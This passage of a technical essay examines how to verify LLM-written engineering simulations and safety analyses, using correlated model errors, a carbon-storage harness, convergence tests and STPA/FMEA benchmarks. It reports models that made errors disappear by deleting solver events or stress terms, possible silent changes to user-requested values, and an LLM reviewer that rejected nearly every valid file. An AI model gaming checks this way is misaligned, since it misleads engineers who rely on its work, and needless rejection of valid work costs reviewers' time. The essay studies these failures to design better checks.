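Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern beyond the missile program. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they tested twelve models on 224 competition-style programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs' errors had been unrelated. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved 24% of the expected improvement. Using different programming languages helped a little, different prompts made almost no difference, and no combination of models outperformed the best single model.

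A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

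The 60% miss rate in the table above is based on this result, but it applies only when the checker is also wrong. A checker that works out its own answer and flags any difference misses an error only if it makes the same one. If it correctly solves half of the problems the first model got wrong, the miss rate falls to 30%, and 3.2% of the designs it passes are wrong.

It is less clear how well multiple-choice results apply to engineering. A design can be wrong in many ways, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong number. But a shared assumption can still lead models to the same wrong answer, as when language models from different companies gave nearly the same wrong mass for the sled.

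The evidence also conflicts on whether better models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026, so the question remains open for the models engineers would use now.

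Deliberately making the two versions different seems to help, but only modestly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) applies this approach to formal specifications, which state in mathematical logic what a program must do. When language models wrote two wrong specifications in the same formal language, the two were equivalent 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. Those rates fell to 22% and 6% when the models used two deliberately different languages.

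Disagreement between two programs is much stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of correctness. If they give clearly different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their programmers are. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 relied on this. Two separately written programs controlled its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew to land with backup procedures. An aircraft can respond safely without knowing which program was wrong, but an engineer choosing between two designs needs to know, and has to find out from something other than the two programs.

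## Checks made outside the model

Two language models can make the same mistake, so an engineer also needs checks whose answers don't come from a language model. These checks compare the work with a law of physics, an exact solution, a measurement or a rule written beforehand. *Reliability by Architecture*, by Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi of Stanford University, describes a harness that accepts or rejects a simulation based on checks like these.

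The harness prepares simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. An operator injects the gas into porous rock beneath a caprock, a dense layer that stops it from rising. The simulation predicts where the gas will go and, in harder cases, how the rock deforms and whether faults slip. GEOS, an open-source simulator, runs the calculation from an input file that can use about 275 kinds of element and nearly 3,000 settings.

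### How the carbon-storage harness works

Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the request, writes the parts of the file that no rule covers, and suggests repairs. Ordinary programs do most of the rest. A simulation goes through these steps:

1. A search program finds GEOS documentation and working example files that resemble the request.
2. The language model chooses how to build the geometry, and a program sets the size of the mesh.
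3. The language model extracts the requested values and writes a first version of the input file.
4. A program repairs the structure of the file. It converts units, matches materials to regions and removes duplicate definitions. Taverniers and colleagues call this normalisation.
5. A program calculates the values that depend on other values, and builds the wells and injection periods from the requested numbers. This is synthesis.
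6. Three checks examine the file.
7. GEOS runs the simulation, and two more checks examine the result.
8. The harness accepts the simulation only if the run finished and every required check passed. Missing data blocks acceptance, just as a failed check does.

The starting pressure shows why synthesis matters. Pressure in brine-filled rock rises with depth at a rate that depends on the brine's density. A 2,000 m column of brine adds 19.6 MPa at a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and 21.6 MPa at 1,100 kg/m³. If a file combines the lower pressure with the higher density, the simulated brine starts to move before injection begins. The harness avoids this by taking the density from the same fluid model that GEOS will use.

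The table gives one error that each of the five checks can catch and one that it can miss.

| Check | Question | Can catch | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | Does the file have a structure that GEOS accepts? | A setting that GEOS no longer supports | A well combined with a fault that GEOS creates during the run, which makes it stop before the first time step |
| Admissibility | Are the values possible and compatible? | Rock with a negative density | Caprock as permeable as the storage rock |
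| Input fidelity | Does the file match the request? | Injection at 5 kg/s instead of 2 | A permeability ten times too high |
| Physics | Does the computed behaviour make physical sense? | Pores that fill 180% of the rock | Injection at 5 kg/s instead of 2 |
| Output fidelity | Do the results match the request or a reference? | Gas that keeps accumulating after injection should have stopped | Caprock as permeable as the storage rock |

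The wrong injection rate appeared during the harness's development. The request was for 2 kg/s over 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The language model wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and never stopped the injection. At 10 kg/s for the whole period, the rock would receive about 3.15 million tonnes of gas instead of 0.25 million. The mass balance was still perfect because GEOS had stored exactly as much gas as the file specified, so only a comparison with the request exposes the error.

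Taverniers and colleagues planted seven errors, one at a time, in a valid file with the pre-run checks switched off. GEOS rejected four of the files, and the physics checks rejected a fifth, which had an impossible porosity. The negative rock density passed because the physics check covers only the density of the fluid. The leaky caprock also passed, and it is harder to find because the results matched those of the correct file over the simulated period. The error could matter greatly over a longer period, since a caprock's permeability largely determines whether the gas stays underground.

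Someone has to compare the caprock's permeability with the requested value for that region. The harness has an input-fidelity check for permeability, but it passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. It catches most unit errors but not a value assigned to the wrong region.

Two checks from earlier sections fit this scheme. Rebuilding the equation from a MOOSE file tests input fidelity, and checking the motor's power balance tests the physics.

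### Eighty attempts at two problems

Taverniers and colleagues tested the harness on two flow problems. One starts with a plume of gas already in the rock, and the other has an injection well and a production well. They added the parts of the harness one at a time and tried each version ten times on each problem.

| Version | Files with a valid structure | Accepted simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
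| Language model without documentation | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and examples added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Normalisation added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Synthesis added | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation and examples, the language model wrote files with the right structure, but the physical values in them were still wrong. Without synthesis, all ten plume simulations in the third version had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. In nine of the ten two-well simulations, the well pressures did not relate to the rock pressure as requested. The tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the run.

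Synthesis depends on normalisation, even though normalisation appears useless in the table. When the researchers reran 20 saved files with synthesis but without normalisation, the harness accepted only nine, compared with all 20 when normalisation was included. Most of the rejected files lacked a regional pressure calculation that the program needed to set the wells.

These results don't show that a language model could never set the pressures correctly. The researchers had switched off repair, so the model couldn't revise a file after a failed run, and it apparently had to write the pressures without running GEOS's fluid model, which they depend on. An agent that could run the fluid model might have done better. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had used both problems while developing the rules and did not test the harness on problems they had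 kept aside.

### Repairs that remove the problem

An early version of the harness let the language model rewrite the whole file after an error. In one case, GEOS had given warnings about events, the entries in the file that specify what it does and when. The rewritten file produced no such warnings, but it lacked the event that started the solver, so GEOS exited without calculating a single time step. Similarly, the models in the MOOSE study deleted stress terms and boundary conditions to get a file to run.

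The harness now limits repairs. If a fixed correction exists for an error, it applies that one. Otherwise, the language model sees the request, the file and the error message, and proposes a change. When the user has supplied the file, these rules apply:

- The proposal must name the exact setting or element that it changes.
- It may delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it.
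- A program checks the edited file before GEOS runs again, and a rejected edit leaves the file as it was.
- If the same error comes back in the same place, the language model may not try the same edit again.
- After a set number of attempts, the problem goes to a person. The general limit is 20, but only two if the simulation ran and then failed a check.

The rules are looser for files that the language model wrote itself. A program stops the language model from removing important parts, such as the solver, but lets it change any value. While repairing a file, the language model could therefore get the simulation to run by changing a number the user had asked for, and only the fidelity checks could catch the change.

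Taverniers and colleagues tested repair on three files, each with one planted error. Each file needed only one edit to fix, and two valid files passed through unchanged. For one repaired file, they compared the pressure, stress and displacement with those from the original file at 33 times and in five regions, and all 495 comparisons matched. However, they chose errors the harness was built to repair, so the test can't show how often repair works on other errors.

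### The log of defaults

If a request leaves a value open, the harness supplies a fixed default. If it detects the gap but has no default, it stops and asks the user. It logs every default with the reason for it but doesn't ask the user to approve the choice.

The log omits the values that the language model chose. The file contains only the final numbers, without showing whether each came from the request or the language model. An engineer who reviews only the log would therefore check only the safer assumptions, because a person considered each logged default when writing the rule, while perhaps nobody considered the language model's choices. The researchers want a future version to record the origin of every value.

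Two other projects address parts of this problem. *GranularGPT* (2026), which simulates granular materials, turns a request into a structured description. Once the description has been checked, fixed rules translate it into the solver's files. An engineer who approves the description therefore knows that it will always produce the same simulation, although that simulation may still be wrong. *MOOSEnger* (2026) describes a harness for MOOSE that links each check's results to the exact version of the file checked. This would expose the edits that some agents made after their last test.

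### A reviewer that rejected almost everything

Taverniers and colleagues also tried a language model as a reviewer. They gave it 12 valid files and 12 copies, each changed to contradict the request in a way the existing checks did not cover. The reviewer found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person.

If 10 of every 100 files were wrong, a reviewer like this would flag all 10, along with about 82 of the 90 good ones. A flag would raise the chance that a file is wrong from 10% to only about 11%. The reviewer's comments could still be useful because they included the actual contradiction each time, but an engineer would have to sort them from many false alarms. The researchers had decided before the test that the reviewer had to approve at least 11 of the 12 valid files, so they left it out of the main evaluation.

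### Balances and known solutions

The numerical checks in the harness are much older than language models. One of them, a conservation balance, compares what enters a system with what leaves it and what stays inside. In the most complex demonstration, with three frictional faults, the user asked for 60 million kg of injected gas, and the final amount was right to within 0.4 kg. This is good evidence that the solver lost no gas, but the total would be the same if all the gas had gone into the wrong layer.

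A comparison with a known solution tests more. For GEOS, the researchers used a 10 m column of wet, porous material with a load on one end. The water carries the load at first, but as it drains out, its pressure falls and the column shortens. The table gives the largest errors at four sampled times.

| Cells along the column | Longest time step | Error in pressure | Error in displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
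| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.05% | 3.32% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.99% | 3.09% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.33% | 1.07% |

Doubling the number of cells barely changed the result, and the displacement was still wrong by about 3%. Most of the error came from the time step. An analyst without the exact answer might have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

Time steps also caused an error in a more realistic case. The researchers started one simulation with a step of about 12 days instead of 17 minutes and switched off a feature that steadies the solver. The simulation finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original's by up to 8.57%.

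### Refining the mesh

Most real problems have no known solution to compare a simulation with, but an engineer can estimate the numerical error by solving the same problem on finer and finer meshes. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* describes this method for fluid flow. As the cells and time steps shrink, the errors they cause should approach zero.

Suppose three meshes give 0.9600, 0.9900 and 0.9975, and each has elements half the size of the one before. If the meshes are fine enough, the result approximately follows

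f(h) = F + C · hᵖ

where h is the element size, F is the value for an infinitely fine mesh, C is a constant, and p is the order of accuracy, which describes how quickly the error shrinks. Subtracting neighbouring results removes F, and dividing the two differences removes C:

2ᵖ = (0.9900 − 0.9600) / (0.9975 − 0.9900) = 0.0300 / 0.0075 = 4, so p = 2

Each halving of the elements therefore cuts the error to a quarter. The same formula gives the limit:

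F = 0.9975 + (0.9975 − 0.9900) / (2² − 1) = 0.9975 + 0.0025 = 1.0000

The finest result is therefore about 0.25% too low. This estimate is called Richardson extrapolation, and Phillips and Roy (2014) point out that it is accurate only if the meshes are fine enough. Three results aren't enough to show that, because almost any three that get closer together as the mesh is refined will give some value of p. A fourth, finer mesh provides a test, and in this example it should give about 0.9994. Engineers also compare p with the order that theory predicts for the type of element.

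A model with the wrong equation or the wrong supports can pass this test. If the three results are values for the deflection of the 6 m beam from the first section, each divided by 2 mm, their limit of 1.0000 exactly matches the formula for fixed ends. But if the real beam rests on simple supports, it sags 10 mm, so the correct limit is 5.

Refinement can also take a lot of computing time, because halving the element size in every direction of a three-dimensional mesh produces eight times as many elements. Taverniers and colleagues have not yet established convergence for either of their two cases that combine flow with deforming rock.

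### How much evidence a decision needs

ASME V&V 40, a medical device standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, ties the amount of evidence a simulation needs to the risk of relying on it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), is based on this standard and divides the risk into two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

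*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies the standard to two uses of one kind of simulation, which predicts how a titanium plate for broken ribs bends. In the first use, a manufacturer changes the number of holes and relies on the simulation alone to show that the plate is still good enough. In the second, the manufacturer sells the plate in new shapes and tests them physically as well as simulating them. A failed plate would do the same harm in both cases, but the first decision depends more on the simulation, so Park and Lee allowed an error of 5% in the first use and 10% in the second.

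Compared with tests of four real plates, the simulation had errors of 2.2% to 4.7% in five measures of stiffness and strength, so it passed the stricter limit. Switching to the simplest four-sided elements at the same mesh size made the simulation overestimate the stiffness by 17%.

The pass is less convincing than it appears, because Park and Lee chose the coefficient of friction between the plate and the test machine's rollers by trying several values and keeping the one that best matched the tests. With a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.2 instead of 0.1, at least one of the five errors would have exceeded 5%. The FDA expects validation to use data that played no part in building the model, but here the calibration and validation data overlapped. The simulation also predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but nobody tested a plate with extra holes.

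NASA's standard uses a similar scheme for spacecraft and other systems. It rates influence and consequence on five levels each:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5: the only evidence | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: the main evidence | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: balanced with other evidence | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
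| 2: minor support | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Simulations in red boxes are clear candidates for the full standard. Managers and a technical authority decide together whether to apply it to those in yellow boxes, and there is no pressing need to apply it to those in green boxes. The Sleipner A analysis would have been in a red box because it was the main or only evidence that the walls would hold, and an error could destroy the platform.

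NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 2 requires the key results to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires all results to agree across the system's full operating range. NASA grades the origin of the data separately, and the upper levels require a known source for every value. A simulation file could not reach those levels if a language model chose some of its numbers without recording a source.

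A handbook by NASA (2026) applies the standard to AI. An AI system can be the model itself, supply inputs to it or automate part of the work, and assessors must consider how each use affects the credibility of the results. Neural surrogates that support critical decisions need the same evaluation as other models. The standard may apply less to chatbots that only assist with the work. But if a chatbot writes a finite element model that predicts how a real structure behaves, it makes sense to apply the standard as strictly as if a person had written the model.

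### The cost of writing the rules

The carbon-storage harness works because people wrote rules for its kind of physics. Adding faults with friction required new rules for the starting stress, the friction law and the flow through the faults, as well as new checks.

Taverniers and colleagues separately tried the approach with OpenFOAM, the fluid-flow program. One problem, with heat moving between five regions, needed 56 consistent files. Even with a complete working example, the language model produced only about 43 of them, and none of its five attempts ran. When fixed rules supplied the missing files, all five ran and passed the checks. But this version relied heavily on templates, which fit only problems that someone has already solved.

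AI can reduce the work of writing rules. The researchers used AI coding tools to help write the harness's rules, checks and tests, and the lead author directed and reviewed the work. This seems a sensible use of AI, because a person can review a rule once and then apply it to many simulations. But a wrong rule affects every simulation that uses it. This is one reason safety standards may call for tool qualification, meaning evidence that the tool can be trusted.

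The checking programs need testing too. Each of fifteen planted violations set off the right physics checks, and correct values set off none. But the researchers entered these numbers directly into the checks, so the test didn't cover the programs that read them from GEOS's output. In a separate test, they reran an expert's file for a public carbon-storage benchmark and compared the amounts of gas with the official GEOS results. The amount of mobile gas in one region agreed to within 1.6% over the whole period, but after 1,000 simulated years the rerun had more than three times as much gas in the seal as the official results. The difference might come from how the researchers calculated the amounts, a change in the software or the file itself. Until someone finds the cause, a check that relies on such an amount could accept a bad simulation or reject a good one.

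A simulation can also pass a check without testing the behaviour that matters. In the demonstration with three faults, all 922 small patches of fault surface stayed stuck together. The friction checks passed, but the run did not show what the simulation would do if a fault slipped. An expert still has to decide whether 45 days of simulated time and this amount of gas are the right conditions to test.

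## Finding the assumptions a design depends on

An engineer can test an assumption only after someone has noticed it. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding assumptions while helping the US Army plan decades ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners start with an existing plan and work out what its writers must have believed about the future.

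They then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change were it false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. The Army's planners expected to fight alongside allies, but that assumption was not load-bearing because their doctrine would have stayed the same if the Army fought alone. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work well was load-bearing, because the doctrine relied on those weapons.

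Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind this doctrine, of which the planners had stated 15. Of the nine they print as examples, they judge only the unstated ones to be arguably load-bearing. To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking for statements that reflect a choice. An army that stresses attack could have stressed defence instead, so the planners must have expected a world that favours attack. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, because no army would plan to train bad ones. Labelling a support "fixed" in a simulation file is a choice that reveals an assumption.

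Suppose an AI system designs the 6 m steel beam from the first section to run above a glass partition, with a gap of 8 mm between them. It models the ends as fixed and reports a sag of 2 mm. The five steps of the method would go like this:

1. List the assumptions. They include the span, the load, the stiffness of the steel and the fixed ends.
2. Pick those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The fixed ends are both. On simple supports the beam would sag 10 mm and press on the glass, and a fabricator may well replace a welded joint with a cheaper bolted one. The stiffness of steel hardly varies, so that assumption is not vulnerable.
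3. Define signposts, which are events that show an assumption is weakening. One would be a request from the fabricator to change the joint.
4. Define shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true. The engineer can write the required stiffness of the joint on the drawing.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. A gap of 15 mm would protect the glass even if the supports turned out to be simple.

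There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they point instead to planners who found it useful. Dewar's later book of the same title adds some anecdotes. In one, from 2000, his team noticed that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economy would keep booming, which surprised the head of planning. The market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn.

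### Warning signs during operation

An assumption can also be true when engineers finish a design and become false years later. Leveson (2015), an engineer at MIT, adapts RAND's method to this problem in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. A leading indicator is a warning sign that a safety assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. Companies often track general figures, such as the maintenance backlog, but Leveson doubts that these predict much. Before it lost the shuttle Columbia, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and she reports that none of them helped predict the loss. She instead derives indicators from the assumptions behind each design.

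Her main example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas leak in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was supposed to keep the chemical cold with a refrigeration unit, but someone had switched the unit off, probably to save money. The plant had also raised the alarm's temperature threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An indicator based on the assumption that the chemical would be kept cold would have tracked whether the refrigeration was running and whether anyone had changed the alarm setting.

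But better indicators might not have been enough at Bhopal. An audit two years earlier had reported many of the faults, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them. Each indicator needs a named person who has to act on it.

Leveson also recommends asking whether an assumption could fail during the life of the system, without estimating how likely that is. She cites the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries as a warning. The assumed rate was one incident per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times that rate.

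Sorting assumptions into "possible" and "impossible" prevents a team from dismissing a hazard with a guessed probability. But it doesn't help the team much in deciding what to work on first, because almost any assumption about a building could fail within 50 years. Leveson herself treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes, which is a judgement about likelihood. An engineer still has to rank the possible failures, and their consequences are usually easier to calculate than their likelihood.

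### Ranking assumptions by consequence

The simplest way to rank assumptions is to change them one at a time and recalculate the result. The beam's deflection is proportional to the fourth power of its span, so a 5% longer span increases the deflection by about 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

| What turns out to be wrong | Change in deflection | New deflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The span is 5% longer | +22% | 2.4 mm |
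| The steel is 5% less stiff | +5% | 2.1 mm |
| The load left out the beam's own weight | about +4% | 2.1 mm |
| The ends are simple supports | five times as much | 10 mm |

Only the wrong supports would make the beam touch the glass. This ranking depends on the 8 mm gap as well as the percentages. If the gap were 2.2 mm, an error in the span would also cause contact.

Changing one value at a time can miss combinations, such as a longer span together with a heavier load. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying all the uncertain inputs together. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is

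S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

An analyst holds an input X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share of the uncertainty in Y due to X alone. A related measure, the total-order index, also counts the interactions of X with other inputs.

For the beam, the analysis can include the joint if a number describes it. Let r be the share of the full fixed-end moment that the joint develops, so r is 0 for a simple support and 1 for a fixed end. The deflection is then

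deflection = (5 − 4r) · wL⁴ / (384EI)

The table compares an analysis that assumes fixed ends with one that treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The uncertainties are made up, and the percentages are approximate.

| Input | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Index with fixed ends | Index with the joint included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load | 10% | 80% | 6% |
| Span | 1% | 13% | 1% |
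| Stiffness of the steel | 3% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Joint | r anywhere from 0 to 1 | not varied | 91% |

With fixed ends, the deflection has a standard deviation of only 0.22 mm, so the beam appears to clear the glass by more than 25 standard deviations. When r can vary, about one beam in four touches the glass, because any r below 0.25 gives a deflection above 8 mm. Both calculations are mathematically sound, but in the first, nobody had listed the joint as an uncertain input.

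A wrong equation is harder to find this way. The graphene reactor simulations that left gas density out of the methane equation would still have produced Sobol indices for every parameter, but changing those parameters would not have restored the missing term. The method also can't reveal a hazard that the calculated result doesn't measure. For example, an analysis of how far a floor sags under a steady load won't show that it bounces when people walk on it. To find such omissions, engineers use methods that start from possible harm or from the parts of the system.

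### Unsafe control actions in a heated tank

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by identifying the harm to prevent. Leveson developed it at MIT and wrote the *STPA Handbook* with John Thomas. The method treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The steam-heated tank from EngDesign is simple enough to show all four steps. Suppose it has a stirrer, a target temperature of 60 °C, and a liquid that gives off harmful vapour above 90 °C.

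The first step is to define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are an injured worker and a spoiled batch. The hazards include liquid above 90 °C and liquid that stays too cold for the process. Writing down the first hazard already reveals an assumption that 90 °C is the right limit for this liquid.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The operator sets the target temperature, the controller moves the steam valve, and a sensor sends the temperature back to the controller. The diagram has no arrow for the liquid level, so the controller cannot detect whether the tank is full.

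In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For opening the steam valve, they are:

| How the action is unsafe | In the tank | Assumption it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The valve stays shut while the liquid cools | The batch can survive a short interruption |
| Given when it is harmful | The valve opens while the tank is nearly empty | Liquid always covers the sensor |
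| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve opens before the stirrer starts | Someone starts the stirrer before the steam |
| Too long or too short | The valve stays open after the liquid is hot enough | The sensor responds about as quickly as the measured curve suggests |

The fourth step explains how each unsafe action could happen. If the tank is nearly empty, the sensor may hang in air at 25 °C. The controller then adds more steam, as designed, without any part having failed. The remedy is a new requirement, such as including a level switch that shuts off the steam before the liquid drops below the sensor.

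Some of these assumptions can then be ranked with the numbers from the design. A controller of the form (19.5s + 1)/(35s) meets all four limits in the EngDesign task. For a delay of θ seconds, its phase margin in degrees is

phase margin = 90 − (180/π) · θ/35

At the estimated delay of 16.5 s, the margin is 63°. It drops below the required 60° when the delay reaches 18.3 s, only 11% longer than estimated. If an installer moves the sensor 1 m down an outlet pipe where the liquid flows at 0.5 m/s, the delay grows by 2 s and the design no longer meets its requirement. The liquid wouldn't overheat as a result, but the design leaves very little room for error in the assumed delay.

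STPA depends heavily on its first step, in which analysts list the hazards. If nobody lists a burst steam pipe, the later steps won't cover its causes. The number of items also grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios.

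### Failure modes of the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method because the analyst starts with each component and predicts how its failure would affect the system. The analyst lists the parts, writes down how each could fail, traces the effect, and notes how the failure would be detected.

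| Part | Way it fails | Effect on the tank | Assumption it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature sensor | Reads 10 °C too low | The liquid runs at 70 °C while the display shows 60 °C | Someone calibrates the sensor often enough |
| Steam valve | Sticks open | The liquid keeps heating | Someone notices and closes a hand valve in time |
| Controller | Loses power | The valve closes or stays where it was, depending on its type | The chosen valve closes without power |
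| Stirrer | The shaft breaks but the motor runs | Hot liquid collects away from the sensor | A running motor means that the liquid is moving |

The phrase "in time" needs a number. If a fully open valve heats the liquid by 2 °C a minute, the liquid rises from 60 °C to 90 °C in 15 minutes. The assumption is then that somebody will notice and reach the hand valve within those 15 minutes, including at night.

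A plain FMEA of these parts could easily miss the nearly empty tank, because no part has failed. STPA is more likely to catch it, while FMEA makes it harder to overlook the broken shaft. The methods also show why an obvious improvement, such as adding a second temperature sensor at the same height, may not help, since both sensors will hang in air when the level drops. Leveson gives a much larger example from the Deepwater Horizon disaster, where the well's blowout preventer had redundant units that shared a failure mode.

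Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to rank the failures. This ranking can mislead. A deadly failure scored 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while a nuisance scored 4, 5 and 4 gets 80. Teams that work only from the top of the list would fix the nuisance first, so severe failures need attention whatever their rank.

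### How well language models do these analyses

Language models can fill in such tables quickly. The system that Liang and Sin (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant diagram and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure.

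Many of the rows may be wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write worksheets from one plant diagram. The models, which included GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, are old by now. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would be valid. The similarity score seems to be a poor guide to whether a worksheet's hazards are real. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures for people to follow.

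Raeisdanaei and colleagues are more positive about STPA. They report that GPT-4o completed parts of it with high accuracy, although an engineer still has to review the output and dismiss incorrect items. The earlier ChatGPT studies they cite found that about half or fewer of the outputs were correct. The difference may be partly because people had already defined the losses and hazards and drawn the control diagram, which GPT-4o received as an image. The test case also came from the *STPA Handbook*, so GPT-4o may have been trained on the published analysis.

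Models seem to do worse when they carry out the whole analysis alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini this way in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness for a model doing STPA, where each step builds on the one before.

The share of valid outputs measures how much a model got wrong or invented, but not how many hazards it missed, so a list can be 100% valid and still leave out the hazard that matters. Counting the misses requires a nearly complete reference list, and companies rarely publish theirs. Liang and Sin did not validate their worksheets directly, citing the shortage of industrial reference data.

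### Rating risks in 3,000 car scenarios

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the hazard analysis that carmakers do under the safety standard ISO 26262. Its 3,000 scenarios come from industrial records of real projects, and all involve a car that accelerates or produces torque when it should not. Safety engineers had rated each scenario for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety level from A, the lowest, to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

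Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first described the hazard and then rated it. They usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how a malfunction would lead to an accident was 0.20. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible descriptions and are weaker at rating risk, but given that low score, the descriptions seem to have had serious problems too.

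Some of that low score may be due to the references. In one published example, the expert described a car on a downhill road 33 m behind another vehicle. The model wrote that the road was straight and left out the distance. Wu and colleagues say the model omitted context, which is clearly true of the distance. But their printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the expert may have added the slope from knowledge the model lacked.

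For the safety level, GPT-5.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each level and then averages the levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A simple program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, the program beat 13 of the 18, although its rule used only whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was within a safe distance.

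One wrong rating can change the result considerably. In another example, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The experts rated this as easy to control and arrived at level B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated the situation as hard to control, which raised the level to D. Overestimating the risk in this way costs money but is cautious.

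Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it. The models underrated hazards more often when they had to write out their reasoning first, so a written explanation is not evidence that a rating is sound. The share of level A to C scenarios they rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C alone, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

The two reviewing engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest, so disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain most of the models' errors. They were reviewing existing analyses, though, and might have agreed less if they had started from scratch. SAFARI also covers only one kind of malfunction, so models might do better or worse on brakes or steering.

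A 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, also reports that language models can suggest new failure modes but are inconsistent in scoring severity, occurrence and detection. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found that a language model, when asked for limits on a system's attributes, gave unsupported numbers in a convincing format and did not warn that it could not calculate them. For now, it makes sense to use models to suggest hazards and to leave the scores to people or to calculations such as the one for the tank's delay.

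The software around the model also needs a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to do STPA. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed before validation errors are resolved, and a system description that has been tampered with and steers the whole analysis.

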